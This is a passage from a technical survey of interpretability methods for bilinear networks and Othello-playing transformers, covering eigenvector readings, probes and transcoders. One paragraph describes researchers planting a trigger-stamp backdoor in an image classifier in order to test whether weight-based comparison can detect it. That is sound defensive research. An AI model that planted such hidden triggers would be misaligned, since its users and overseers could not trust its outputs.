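The rule happens to suit a bilinear layer almost perfectly, since the layer computes quadratic functions and the rule needs only one squared term.

Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain why this might matter in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*. They consider training that moves an interaction matrix towards a correct target matrix, and split both into the same set of independent patterns. If cᵢ is the network's current weight on pattern i and sᵢ is the correct weight, then under their assumptions

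rate of change of cᵢ = −(aᵢ² + bᵢ²)(cᵢ − sᵢ),

where aᵢ and bᵢ measure how strongly the layer's two weight matrices already represent the pattern. Each weight moves towards its correct value without interfering with the others. If the correct matrix contains only one pattern, that pattern grows and the others shrink towards zero, much as Pearce and colleagues observed.

The derivation assumes small initial weights and a training loss that compares the two matrices directly, whereas a classifier learns from labelled images. The derivation therefore suggests an explanation for the single large eigenvalue but does not prove that explanation. Nema and colleagues also found in experiments that networks with multiplicative layers recovered the structure of algebraic tasks, such as arithmetic modulo 97, better than networks with ordinary nonlinear functions. They limit their claim to tasks with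 this kind of structure.

Casper's second challenge used a less convenient rule and had a different outcome. A small transformer was trained to sort pairs of whole numbers into two classes, which were defined by a function that combined several inequalities with a remainder after division by 8. In their companion post, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how the network chose its labels but argued that it had never learned the original function. Casper accepted this and concluded that the network seemed to interpolate between nearby examples.

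An exact decomposition would not necessarily have helped find the formula. If a bilinear layer had one input for each possible first number and one for each possible second number, its interaction matrix could store the correct label for every pair. A researcher could read this table from the weights without error and still not find the formula that produced it.

Using only one template also hides a known limitation. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) warn in *Weight-based Decomposition* that eigenvectors must be at right angles to each other, so a single meaningful pattern may be split among several of them. Suppose a rule looked for either of two overlapping templates, a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), and the network computed (a · x)² + (b · x)². The eigenvectors would point along a + b, with eigenvalue 1.6, and a − b, with eigenvalue 0.4. Neither matches a template that the rule uses.

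The same paper notes that one eigenvector can contain two unrelated patterns, one in its positive entries and the other in its negative entries. This makes an eigenvector harder to interpret in an ordinary digit classifier, but it helped with Casper's rule because the target and its complement are such a pair.

### Testing a network that was not built for the method

A stronger test would start with an ordinary network. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) shows how to approximate a trained MLP with a quadratic function, which one can then split into eigenvectors. The approximation minimises the average squared error over an assumed distribution of inputs. For an MNIST classifier with one hidden ReLU layer, the quadratic approximations explained over 95 per cent of the variance in the outputs, even at the end of training.

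This approach loses two advantages of bilinear layers because its description is inexact and depends on assumptions about the inputs. For MNIST, the full calculation required too much computation, so Belrose and Rigg started from a simpler distribution and adjusted the result using artificial samples that imitate the dataset. Their derivation covers fully connected layers but not the convolutional network that Casper used.

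One could still train a ReLU network with one hidden layer on Casper's rule and check whether the target appears in the quadratic approximation. It probably would, because a parabola approximates two one-sided detectors reasonably well. But for the same reason, the approximation would merge the two groups of detectors into one squared term, so it would recover the template but misdescribe how the network uses it.

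To test for the mechanism itself, researchers need to control more than the labels. Sharkey and colleagues mention interchange intervention training, which can train a conventional network to implement a chosen algorithm. During training, researchers copy selected activations from one input to another and reward the network for giving the answer the algorithm would give after the same swap. For Casper's rule, they could train one network to use two separate detectors and another to use a single score. The labels would be identical, so an interpretability method would have to distinguish the mechanisms to pass.

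## Bilinear digit classifiers with no known circuit

In the test with Casper's rule, Pearce and colleagues knew which template to look for. They also trained one-layer bilinear networks to recognise MNIST digits and to classify clothing images from Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset. The labels name the digit or garment but give no rule for recognising it, and nobody had worked out a circuit for these networks. The researchers therefore had to rely on how the eigenvectors looked and on several indirect checks.

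### Strokes of a 5 and edges of trousers

Each digit has its own logit, and so its own interaction matrix and eigenvectors. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom segment. The negative eigenvectors, which lower the logit, mostly respond to strokes that a 5 should not have, such as an upward curve in the top right. The strongest negative eigenvector for 4 likewise responds to a stroke that would turn a 4 into a 9.

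On Fashion-MNIST, the top eigenvectors detect edges, such as those around the gap between trouser legs. Each detector has positive pixels on one side of the edge and negative pixels on the other, so its term is large when only one side is bright.

Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit are sizeable, but none dominates the way the largest one did for Casper's rule, where it was 0.19 and the next largest in magnitude was −0.04. For the digit 5, the leading positive eigenvalues lie between 0.10 and 0.14, and the leading negative ones between −0.10 and −0.18.

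### Why recognisable patterns are weak evidence

An eigenvector's appearance can be a poor guide to what it does. In an earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues found that the three images that most strongly activate the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 are all 4s. They suggest that a negative eigenvector, which responds to horizontal lines across the middle, cancels the effect.

They also examined a badly drawn 5 that the network classified correctly. The positive eigenvectors raised the scores for 5, 6 and 8 about equally, and the network output 5 because the negative eigenvectors lowered its score least. Someone looking only at the positive eigenvectors could not have predicted the answer.

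Digit-shaped weights can also appear in a network with no hidden layer. *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (2025) compares two linear MNIST classifiers trained with different losses. Their accuracies were 92.50 and 92.49 per cent, but only the second had weights that looked like digits. Each network only adds up weighted pixels, so the resemblance is not evidence of a more elaborate mechanism.

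Training has a similar effect on the bilinear networks. Pearce and colleagues trained five of them with different amounts of random noise in the images. Without noise, the top eigenvectors were concentrated on certain outlying pixels, a sign of overfitting. With more noise, they looked increasingly like digits. The strongest noise had a norm (overall size) of 1, compared with about 0.3 for an average digit. Even so, accuracy changed much less than the eigenvectors did, ranging only from 97.2 to 98.1 per cent across the five networks.

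This makes the eigenvectors useful for spotting overfitting. But researchers trained these networks in a way that produces clean patterns, so the patterns are not evidence that the method would make other networks equally readable.

The effect of noise on the number of important eigenvectors is less clear. In their main text, Pearce and colleagues write that more noise concentrates the eigenvalues in fewer directions. In an appendix, they measured this with

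(sum of the eigenvalues' sizes)² / (sum of their squares),

which equals n for n eigenvalues of equal size and is close to 1 if one dominates. By this measure, more noise increased the number of important eigenvectors. The measurement is the better guide.

### Similarity across training runs

If the eigenvectors were accidents of a network's random starting weights, they would differ between training runs. Pearce and colleagues trained each size of network five times and compared the eigenvectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The top eigenvectors had an average similarity between 0.8 and 0.9, depending on network size. These values correspond to angles of about 37 and 26 degrees, so the eigenvectors are close but not identical.

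The earlier paper reports similarities of about 0.9 for roughly the top five eigenvectors per digit, but it compared each eigenvector with its best match in the other network, which favours high scores. The top eigenvectors of networks with 30 dimensions had a similarity of 0.5 to 0.6 with those of networks with 300 dimensions.

Random directions are too easy a comparison, because two of them in an image of 784 pixels would have a similarity close to zero, while any two patterns made of smooth strokes in the middle of the image are likely to overlap. Pearce and colleagues note that eigenvectors for different digits can have considerable similarity. Reporting that similarity alongside the one for repeated runs would show how much of the 0.8 to 0.9 is specific to each digit.

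The check shows that training leads to similar patterns from different starting points, but it cannot show that these are the right patterns. Every run used the same data, kind of network and decomposition, so any distortion the decomposition introduces would recur in every run.

### Keeping only a few eigenvectors

To test whether the top eigenvectors are sufficient for the task, Pearce and colleagues kept those with the largest eigenvalues for each digit, deleted the rest and measured the accuracy. They report that keeping only a few lowered accuracy by about 0.01 per cent, which is one image in MNIST's test set of 10,000. In the earlier paper, keeping ten eigenvectors per digit, positive and negative together, lowered accuracy by less than 1 per cent.

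A much simpler function performs almost as well as the full network. This is informative because the interaction matrices could have needed hundreds of terms. But the leading eigenvectors always give the closest approximation to a matrix for a given number of terms, so the check mainly measures how simple the matrix is. One could also write the shortened matrix as a sum of other, non-perpendicular patterns without changing the accuracy. MNIST is also an easy test, since a linear classifier already gets 92.5 per cent of the images right.

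### Adversarial masks built from the weights

Pearce and colleagues tested whether the eigenvectors affect the network's answers by using them to build adversarial masks, which are patterns added to an image to make the network misclassify it. They built the masks without running the network.

Simply adding an eigenvector to the image might activate other eigenvectors that overlap with it. The researchers therefore took a set of ten top positive eigenvectors and calculated a mask m for each, such that

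v · m = 1 for the chosen eigenvector and v · m = 0 for the others.

Suppose the set contains only v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The mask for v₁ is (1, −0.75), since its dot product with v₂ is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. This mask does not resemble v₁, just as the masks for the digit 3 do not look like a 3.

Pearce and colleagues compared the masks with ones whose pixels they had shuffled at random. On a network trained with moderate noise, the masks for 3 lowered accuracy significantly more than the shuffled ones and made the network answer "3" more often. They plot these effects but do not state their size in the text.

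Because the decomposition is exact, adding the mask at strength s was certain to change the eigenvector's term from λ(v · x)² to λ(v · x + s)². The experiment showed that this change is large enough to alter answers on real images.

Shuffling keeps the mask's pixel values but destroys its shape, so the result shows that the pixels' arrangement matters. But shuffling is a weak baseline because a shuffled mask resembles random noise, which this network had learned to ignore. A harder comparison would use other smooth patterns, such as the average 3 minus the average of the other digits, or random mixtures of the ten eigenvectors. If mixtures worked equally well, the masks would be evidence for the space the eigenvectors span but not for the individual eigenvectors.

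A second mask is more impressive as a prediction from weights, because nobody would recognise the causally relevant pattern as a digit. In a network trained without noise, the eigenvectors had shown overfitting near the image's edge. The researchers restricted the mask to pixels active in less than 1 per cent of images, and it again did more damage than a random mask.

### Are the eigenvectors the network's own units?

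None of these checks shows that the network computes with the eigenvectors. In the earlier example of a rule with two overlapping templates, the eigenvectors matched neither template because they had to be perpendicular. They would still recur in every training run that learned those templates, keeping both eigenvectors would preserve full accuracy, and a mask built from either could change the answer.

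The two eigenvectors for the top stroke of a 5 could be an example of this. If the network responds to the stroke over a continuous range of positions, the decomposition still has to divide that range into perpendicular patterns. Pearce and colleagues suggest trying methods without this requirement.

Similar eigenvalues cause a further difficulty. If two eigenvalues are equal, one can rotate their eigenvectors together within the plane they span without changing the function. If they are close but not equal, a small difference between two networks can rotate the eigenvectors by a large angle. In both cases, the plane may be more meaningful than either direction. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reports that a related method, applied to language models, similarly recovered a stable space although the individual directions differed.

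Even an exact description of a function does not determine how the network computes it. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026), Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues point out that bilinear layers with different weights can compute the same function. The earlier example computed x₁² − x₂² in one hidden unit by multiplying x₁ + x₂ by x₁ − x₂. Two units that square x₁ and x₂ separately would give the same output and the same eigenvectors, although the single unit never computes either square.

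The digit classifiers' predictions depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same quadratic function to all ten logits would change every interaction matrix but no prediction. For Casper's task, Pearce and colleagues decomposed the difference between the two logits, which avoids this ambiguity. For the digits, they decomposed each logit separately, so part of each pattern may not affect the prediction. Subtracting the average of the ten matrices from each matrix before decomposing it would remove that part.

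### A modified activation function

Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, tried to keep the readable eigenvectors while improving performance. Their layer, SQS-GLU, computes (Wx) ⊙ σ(W′x), where

σ(z) = (z − 0.01 sgn(z)) / (1 + 0.5|z|)

and sgn(z) is the sign of z. The function leaves small values nearly unchanged and shrinks large ones: 0.2 becomes about 0.17, 2 becomes about 1, and 10 becomes about 1.7.

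In two-layer networks, the change raised accuracy from 97.80 to 97.85 per cent on MNIST and from 84.61 to 86.16 per cent on Fashion-MNIST. Abohwo and Mosen compared eigenvectors in one-layer networks, averaging over five runs. The similarity between SQS-GLU and bilinear eigenvectors was about 0.95 for the most important ones and never fell below 0.5.

That is higher than the 0.8 to 0.9 between repeated runs of the same bilinear network, though the two studies used different amounts of noise and weight decay. It suggests that the data and training procedure largely determine the top eigenvectors.

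The result also makes similarity weaker evidence that a reading is correct. Because σ is not linear, the eigenvectors of an SQS-GLU layer no longer describe its computation exactly, yet they look just as convincing. Abohwo and Mosen do not report how well the eigenvectors predict the layer's output. They also chose the constants 0.01 and 0.5 partly because these gave the most interpretable eigenvectors, so the clear patterns are not an independent success.

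### Deeper image networks

Pearce and colleagues analyzed an MNIST classifier with two bilinear layers by decomposing the second layer into eigenvectors and then treating each eigenvector as an output of the first layer. For most digits, the second layer had one prominent positive and one prominent negative eigenvalue. They suggested that the corresponding patterns help to separate a true 6 from shapes that resemble one. The approach does not scale, because a network with 300 dimensions already has 300 × 300 = 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors for each digit.

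Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, simplify all the layers together instead. Their algorithm ranks the directions between two layers by how much they contribute to the network's whole function, and removes the least important. They applied it to a three-layer network trained on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs on which a linear model reaches only 23 per cent accuracy. The network reached about 85 per cent, and the algorithm could remove about 70 per cent of its dimensions without any loss.

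Decomposing each layer on its own would have missed this structure. With that method, the connections between layers appeared to use 83 to 229 directions, compared with 2 to 13 when the algorithm accounted for the whole network.

In the first two layers, about 90 per cent of the weight norm was in terms that multiply an input by a constant, which makes those layers nearly linear. Dooms and colleagues could therefore trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels as if the earlier layers were linear, and the resulting images look like typical digits. The tracing ignores the remaining interactions, which could still matter for some images despite their small share of the norm. Deleting them and measuring the accuracy would show how much they matter.

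The network is also a weak test of how well the method handles depth, because a one-layer version reached 83.8 per cent and the two extra layers added only 1.6 points. A deeper network that relied on interactions in its early layers would be harder to interpret this way.

*Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) extends the eigendecomposition to bilinear convolutional layers, in which each eigenvector is a small filter. This extends the method to networks more like the one in Casper's challenge, though it still requires bilinear layers.

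### Planting a known change

Researchers can create a partial reference answer by changing a network in a known way. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a one-layer bilinear network on SVHN and then added a backdoor by stamping a small black diamond on 10 per cent of the training images and labelling those images "9". The network then answered "9" for 96 per cent of stamped images and classified 81 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.

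They compared versions of the network from before and after the change, using a similarity score calculated from the symmetric interaction matrices. The score is 1 only if two networks compute the same function, up to a positive factor. To measure how clearly the score separated the two groups, they subtracted the average similarity between groups from the average within them. The gap was 0.24 for the whole network and 0.43 for the digit 9 alone. Comparing outputs on ordinary images gave a gap of only 0.09. Comparing outputs on stamped images gave 0.62, but requires knowing about the stamp.

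This confirms that one can use the weights to locate a change that is hard to detect with ordinary images. The method requires a version of the network from before the change, and it identifies the affected output but not the pattern that triggers it. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that they show they can detect changes more thoroughly than they show they can attribute them to components. Since the stamp's shape and position are known, a natural next test is to check whether it appears in the eigenvectors for 9.

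## Othello networks and the rules of the game

The rules of Othello provide a reference answer, which the digit classifiers lacked. Most published tests use a network called Othello-GPT or a smaller version of it. Nobody appears to have published an eigenvector analysis of a bilinear network trained on Othello, so the evidence comes from ordinary transformers and from methods that combine weights with activations.

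### The game and the network

Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with a disc on each of the four central squares. A player must place each disc on an empty square from which an unbroken straight line of the opponent's discs leads to one of the player's own discs. The enclosed discs then change colour. A player who has no legal move misses a turn, and a game lasts at most 60 moves.

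Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, use the term "board pattern" for each such arrangement of an empty square, one to six opposing discs, and one of the player's own discs. A move is legal if at least one of its patterns is on the board. They count 1,036 patterns, but 76 of these are for the four central squares, which are never empty, so only 960 can make a move legal.

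Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers, a residual stream of 512 numbers and about 25 million weights. Its makers trained it on 20 million games, each written as a list of squares such as "D3, E3". The data contained no board, colours or rules. Each move was chosen at random from the legal ones, so the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability, and the network had no strategy to learn.

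The network's most likely move is illegal only about 0.01 per cent of the time. But in *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises during the game, to 7.1 per cent at move 58.

### A board in terms of "mine" and "theirs"

Researchers used linear probes to look for the board state in the network's activations. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a known fact from activations, in this case the state of one square. With three possible states for each of 64 squares, the probes use 192 directions.

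The accuracy of linear probes depends on how the squares are labelled. When researchers used the labels black, white and empty, linear probes were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time, while small nonlinear networks had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda instead labelled each square "mine", "theirs" or "empty" from the viewpoint of the player to move. With these labels, linear probes were right more than 99 per cent of the time from the end of layer 4 (counting from 0).

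Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opposing disc, and let t be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour is then m × t, with +1 for black and −1 for white. If a network stores m and t separately, a linear probe can read ownership, which is m, but not colour, because the probe can add m and t but cannot multiply them.

The network also uses this board to predict legal moves. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) changed the activations so that the probes decoded a different state for a chosen square. In 1,000 test positions, the network's predictions then matched the legal moves on the altered board with almost no errors.

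*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) checked for a second copy of the board by deleting the probe directions from the activations after layer 5 and training new probes on the remainder. Accuracy fell from 99.4 to 33 per cent, which is chance for three options, so no other linear copy remained at that depth.

The 192 directions are also related to one another. Lee and colleagues built them from one vector per square and one per state, and reached 99 per cent accuracy with 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304. Their probe is bilinear because it multiplies the two vectors together, but Othello-GPT itself has ordinary MLPs.

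All these results come from activations, and the researchers had to know the true board to train the probes. The results show that the network represents the board, but not how its weights compute that representation.

### Many local rules

Lin and colleagues found evidence that Othello-GPT combines many rules, each confined to a small part of the board. It can't update the board after each move, as a person would, because that can take 60 sequential steps and the model has only eight layers.

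The clearest example is neuron 421 in layer 1. When the last move was A4 and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule doesn't depend on whose discs are on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the error. The rule applies only to these squares, not to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board.

For legal moves, Lin and colleagues compared neurons with board patterns using the F1 score. This score combines how often a neuron's patterns are present when it activates with how often it activates when they are present, and 1 is perfect. They found 610 neurons that scored above 0.99, each covering patterns that make one particular move legal. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2 per cent of all patterns, or 90.6 per cent when the threshold was lowered to 0.9. If these are shares of all 1,036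 patterns, the second figure amounts to about 98 per cent of the patterns that can occur.

Removing one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5 per cent on average. Removing one in the last layer raised the probability by 15 per cent, so those neurons make legal moves less likely, perhaps to keep their probabilities equal.

Lin and colleagues' best guess is that the network's whole method is a collection of such rules, though they could not rule out a more compact algorithm alongside them. A reader argued in a comment on their post that a transformer may have few alternatives, because it cannot compute the next board from the finished board of an earlier move. Both boards are complete only at the same late layer.

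The local rules are a less certain reference than the rules of the game because researchers inferred them from activations, probes and ablations, much as Hanna and colleagues inferred the greater-than circuit. Singh and colleagues also cite work suggesting that a more general mechanism, which a list of local rules would miss, accounts for some of the disc flipping.

### Comparing neuron weights with board directions

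A neuron's input weights form a vector in the same space as the residual stream. The cosine similarity between that vector and the probe direction for, say, "C4 is theirs" indicates how strongly the neuron responds to that fact. However, the probe direction comes from activations rather than weights.

Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, using an Othello-GPT they had trained. For each square, they counted the neurons whose similarity to the "mine" direction was above 0.2. Random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04, so this threshold excludes most accidental matches.

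The resulting maps were spread over the whole board. Sparse autoencoders trained on the activations gave maps with more structure, such as an emphasis on corners and edges in the first layer, and Du and colleagues considered these more informative. But the rules apply to every square, so a network that tracks the whole board should have neurons that respond to squares everywhere, and the spread-out maps may be correct. The two kinds of map also differ in what they count, since the first counts neurons aligned with a direction and the autoencoder maps count features that predict a square's state.

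Singh and colleagues came closer to testing rules. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict the activation from the answers to a series of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board, the last move and the discs it flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

The researchers then checked the trees against the weights. For each neuron, they listed the facts about the board whose probe directions had unusually high or low similarity to the neuron's input weights, and measured how many of those facts the neuron's tree also used. The trees matched these lists better than sparse linear regression or another rule-learning method did.

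In this test, the weights helped provide the reference and the activation-based description was tested against it, which is the reverse of the GPT-2 tests. The reference is also incomplete, because it lists the facts that influence a neuron but not how the neuron combines them. A neuron that activates only when three conditions hold together could have the same list as one that responds a little to each.

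Singh and colleagues tested the combinations more directly with an ablation. For each square, they chose two different three-square patterns that make a move there legal. They removed the neurons whose trees matched one pattern, then compared positions containing only that pattern with positions containing only the other. Outside the central 4×4 area, the move's probability fell below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of positions with the targeted pattern and 0.76 per cent of positions with the other. This drop was about ten times as common where the trees predict it. But the probability did not fall that far in more than 92 per cent of positions with the targeted pattern, so other parts of the network must contribute too.

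The trees are also too shallow for many of the rules. A pattern with n opposing discs has n + 2 conditions, since one square must also be empty and another must hold the current player's disc. Four questions are enough only if n is 1 or 2, which is true of 596 of the 1,036 patterns. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their trees may miss conjunctions of five or more conditions.

### Sparse features and transcoders

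In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to break the outputs of an Othello transformer's components into features. They then traced, without patching, how earlier features contribute to later ones. Like an attribution graph, such a trace depends on which features are active in a particular game.

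In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) applied transcoders to a six-layer network for 6×6 Othello. Of the network's top n predictions in each position, where n is the number of legal moves, 99.62 per cent were legal. For each MLP, Zhang trained a transcoder with 8,192 features, then fitted decision trees to predict the features' activations from about 700 yes-or-no facts about each position.

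Many features in the early layers follow simple rules. One in layer 0 is active until either of two particular squares has been played. The share of features with an F1 score above 0.99 fell from 58.1 per cent in layer 0 to 1.8 per cent in layer 5, which Zhang interprets as a shift from simple facts to complex representations.

The trend depends on the threshold, however. Zhang's counts give these shares:

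| Layer | Features tested | F1 above 0.99 | F1 above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 258 | 58.1% | 84.9% |
| 1 | 444 | 16.7% | 75.7% |
| 2 | 647 | 10.4% | 67.5% |
| 3 | 896 | 4.9% | 48.7% |
| 4 | 542 | 4.1% | 57.6% |
| 5 | 2,938 | 1.8% | 70.8% |

With the looser threshold, the share rises again after layer 3. Zhang notes that many of the trees that score well in these later layers are too complicated for a person to understand, so a high F1 score does not guarantee a readable rule.

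The scores may also overstate how well the rules identify rare features. Zhang trained the trees on equal numbers of positions where a feature was active and inactive, and may have calculated the scores on balanced samples too. Suppose a feature is active in 1 position out of 100, and its tree identifies every such position but also predicts activity in 1 per cent of the rest. About 99 per cent of its positive predictions would be right on a balanced sample, compared with about half in real games.

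Dunefsky and colleagues trained their transcoders to reproduce each MLP's output, but Zhang trained transcoders only to keep the network's next-move predictions accurate while using few features. Legal-move accuracy with Zhang's transcoders was between 99.3 and 99.6 per cent. However, a transcoder could produce a different output from the MLP's that leads the later layers to the same moves, so these results don't establish Zhang's conclusion that the remaining uninterpretable features reflect the network's own representations.

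Zhang changed feature activations in six experiments to confirm that the features affect predictions, but all six used a single game. The thesis does not trace complete circuits or analyse the input-invariant connections between features.

One independent researcher calculated such connections in a three-layer network for 6×6 Othello, after training transcoders and sparse autoencoders on it. The strongest path to the move A1 passed through a feature for "A1 empty, A2 theirs, A3 mine", one of the patterns that make A1 a legal move. This Othello test is the closest to the one on GPT-2 small. But the researcher examined only one move in detail, labelled the features by the positions that activated them, and did not test the path with an intervention.

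| Test | Evidence from weights | Evidence from activations |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Neurons' direct effects on moves and on the board representation | Probes, neuron activations, ablations |
| Du and colleagues | Neurons' input weights | Probes, sparse autoencoders |
| Singh and colleagues | Neurons' input weights, used to check the trees | Probes, decision trees, ablations |
| He and colleagues | Vectors that connect features | Features and their activations in particular games |
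| Zhang | No separate analysis | Transcoder training, decision trees, interventions |
| Independent 6×6 project | Connections between features | Training and labelling of the features |

### What an eigenvector reading of a rule would look like

If someone trained a bilinear network on Othello and decomposed its interaction matrices into eigenvectors, even a correct result might be hard to recognise, because the rules of Othello are conjunctions of several conditions.

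Let x₁ be 1 if a square is theirs and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ be 1 if the next square is mine and 0 otherwise. The product x₁x₂ is 1 only if both conditions hold. Its symmetric interaction matrix has rows (0, ½) and (½, 0). Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1) gives (½, ½), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (−½, ½). The eigenvectors are therefore (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue ½, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −½. Written in terms of them, the product is

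x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

| x₁ | x₂ | Positive term | Negative term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A person would describe this rule with the two conditions "theirs" and "mine". The rule can also be written exactly in terms of the eigenvectors, but they correspond to the sum and difference of the conditions, not to the individual conditions. Neither term can be dropped to simplify this description, because the eigenvalues are equal in size. The positive term alone would give ¼ when only one condition holds. Casper's rule was much easier to read because a single eigenvector dominated.

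More trouble arises when several patterns can make the same move legal. Suppose the output is x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, where each product stands for a different line. Two eigenvectors share the eigenvalue ½, so their directions are not fixed. A program could return either (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1, 1)/√2, which keep the lines separate, or (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 and (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, which mix them.

The interaction matrix itself would be easier to read here if its rows and columns stood for facts about the board. The entry for x₁ and x₂ would be ½, as would the entry for x₃ and x₄, and the entries linking the two lines would be zero. In a transformer, researchers would first have to find the directions for these facts, probably with probes, so the analysis would depend partly on activations.

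### Why long lines need more than one bilinear layer

A line with one opposing disc needs only one bilinear layer, even though it has three conditions. Let e be 1 if the chosen square is empty. The layer can calculate

x₁x₂ − 9(1 − e),

with the help of constant terms. The penalty of 9 rules out occupied squares, and it is large enough even if the layer adds up such products in all eight directions. The total is positive only if the square is empty and at least one of these short lines is complete.

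When a move flanks two opposing discs, three conditions remain after the penalty accounts for the empty square: the first and second discs must be theirs, and the third must be mine. The product of these conditions, x₁x₂x₃, has degree three, but a bilinear layer produces terms of degree two at most.

No quadratic function can replace that product exactly. Let q(s) be a quadratic function of the number of conditions that hold, s. Every quadratic satisfies

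q(3) − 3q(2) + 3q(1) − q(0) = 0.

If q is zero for 0, 1 and 2 conditions, it must also be zero for 3. (Weighting the conditions differently does not help, because averaging over their possible orders would give a quadratic in s again.)

An approximation such as s² − 2s can still work for a single line. It equals 0, −1, 0 and 3 as s goes from 0 to 3, so a complete line stands out. But three other lines that each meet only one condition would contribute −3 in total and cancel it. Such errors matter because the network has to check many lines for every square.

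Stacking layers solves this problem because each bilinear layer can double the degree. Two layers reach degree four, and three reach degree eight. The longest line has six opposing discs and one of the player's own, so it needs a product of seven conditions. The first layer can multiply the six opposing discs in pairs. The second can multiply two of those pairs together and the remaining pair by the player's own disc, and the third can multiply the two results. This assumes that the board state is already available, and Othello-GPT takes several layers to compute it.

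A transformer built entirely from multiplications would reach the necessary polynomial degree quickly. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues describe a bilinear form of attention that multiplies two linear attention patterns, and its output already has degree five. Interpreting such a transformer would be harder, because the layer-by-layer decomposition of Pearce and colleagues would give about 134 million first-layer eigenvectors for each output of a model with three layers of width 512.

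A simpler test would start with one layer and the board as input. Researchers could train a bilinear network to predict only moves that enclose a single disc, and check whether the products "theirs × mine" appear in its interaction matrices. They could then add a second layer and moves that enclose two discs, and check whether the method still recovers the rule.

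## How much of each reading came from the weights alone

Reading a bilinear Othello transformer from its weights would probably need some help from probes, and most published tests rely on similar help. Data or prior knowledge can enter a reading at five steps: training a substitute for part of the network, choosing prompts, choosing which output to explain, selecting features, and naming them. The last column of the table covers a negation circuit that Pearce and colleagues found in a small bilinear language model.

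| Step | Transcoders, greater-than | Cross-layer transcoders, greater-than | Bilinear classifier, hidden rule | Bilinear language model, negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a substitute | On web text | On web text | None | None for the MLP, but sparse autoencoders for its inputs and outputs |
| Choosing prompts | 100 date prompts | One date prompt, then about 100 | None | Text, to measure the fit |
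| Choosing the output | Year tokens | Ten likeliest next tokens | True minus False | One autoencoder feature, picked by hand |
| Selecting features | Variance on the prompts | Contribution on one prompt, then by hand | Largest eigenvalue | Largest interactions and eigenvalues |
| Naming features | Top tokens, from weights | Heatmaps and text examples | Comparison with the known target | Text examples |

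The hidden-rule test comes closest to a reading from weights alone. The researchers used prior knowledge mainly at the end, when they recognised the main eigenvector as a target image they already had. At the other extreme, Goodfire used activations at every step.

The transcoder test lies in between. Dunefsky and colleagues calculated the connections from weights, but they chose which ones to calculate using the published circuit and runs on date prompts. Without that information, they would have had 120 heads between MLP 0 and MLP 10 and 24,576 features in the MLP 10 transcoder to choose from. That makes about 2.9 million head-feature pairs, each with its own ranking of MLP 0 features.

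### Why a transcoder's weights depend on data

The connection between two transcoder features is the same for every input, but the two vectors that determine it were learned from the MLPs' activations. Different training text could produce different features, and therefore different connections.

Suppose an MLP turns a single number x into its absolute value, and the training text produces only positive values of x. A transcoder with one feature that outputs ReLU(x) would imitate the MLP perfectly on that text. If a new text produced x = −2, the MLP would output 2 and the transcoder would output 0. The feature's connections would be unchanged, but they would no longer describe what the MLP does.

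Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined how closely transcoder features correspond to anything in the MLP. They call a feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder nearly align with the input and output weights, respectively, of a single neuron. They then trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, changing only the random starting weights.

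When the transcoder had about 32,000 features, about 9,800 of them had a close match in the other run, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. Expanding it to a million features raised the number of matches to only 22,000. Most connections calculated from such a transcoder would therefore involve features that a second training run might not produce.

In transcoders that keep a fixed number of features active per token, many of the other features also stayed close to their random starting directions. The median cosine similarity with the starting direction was 0.48, compared with roughly zero for neuron features. In another common type of transcoder, most active features moved well away from their starting directions.

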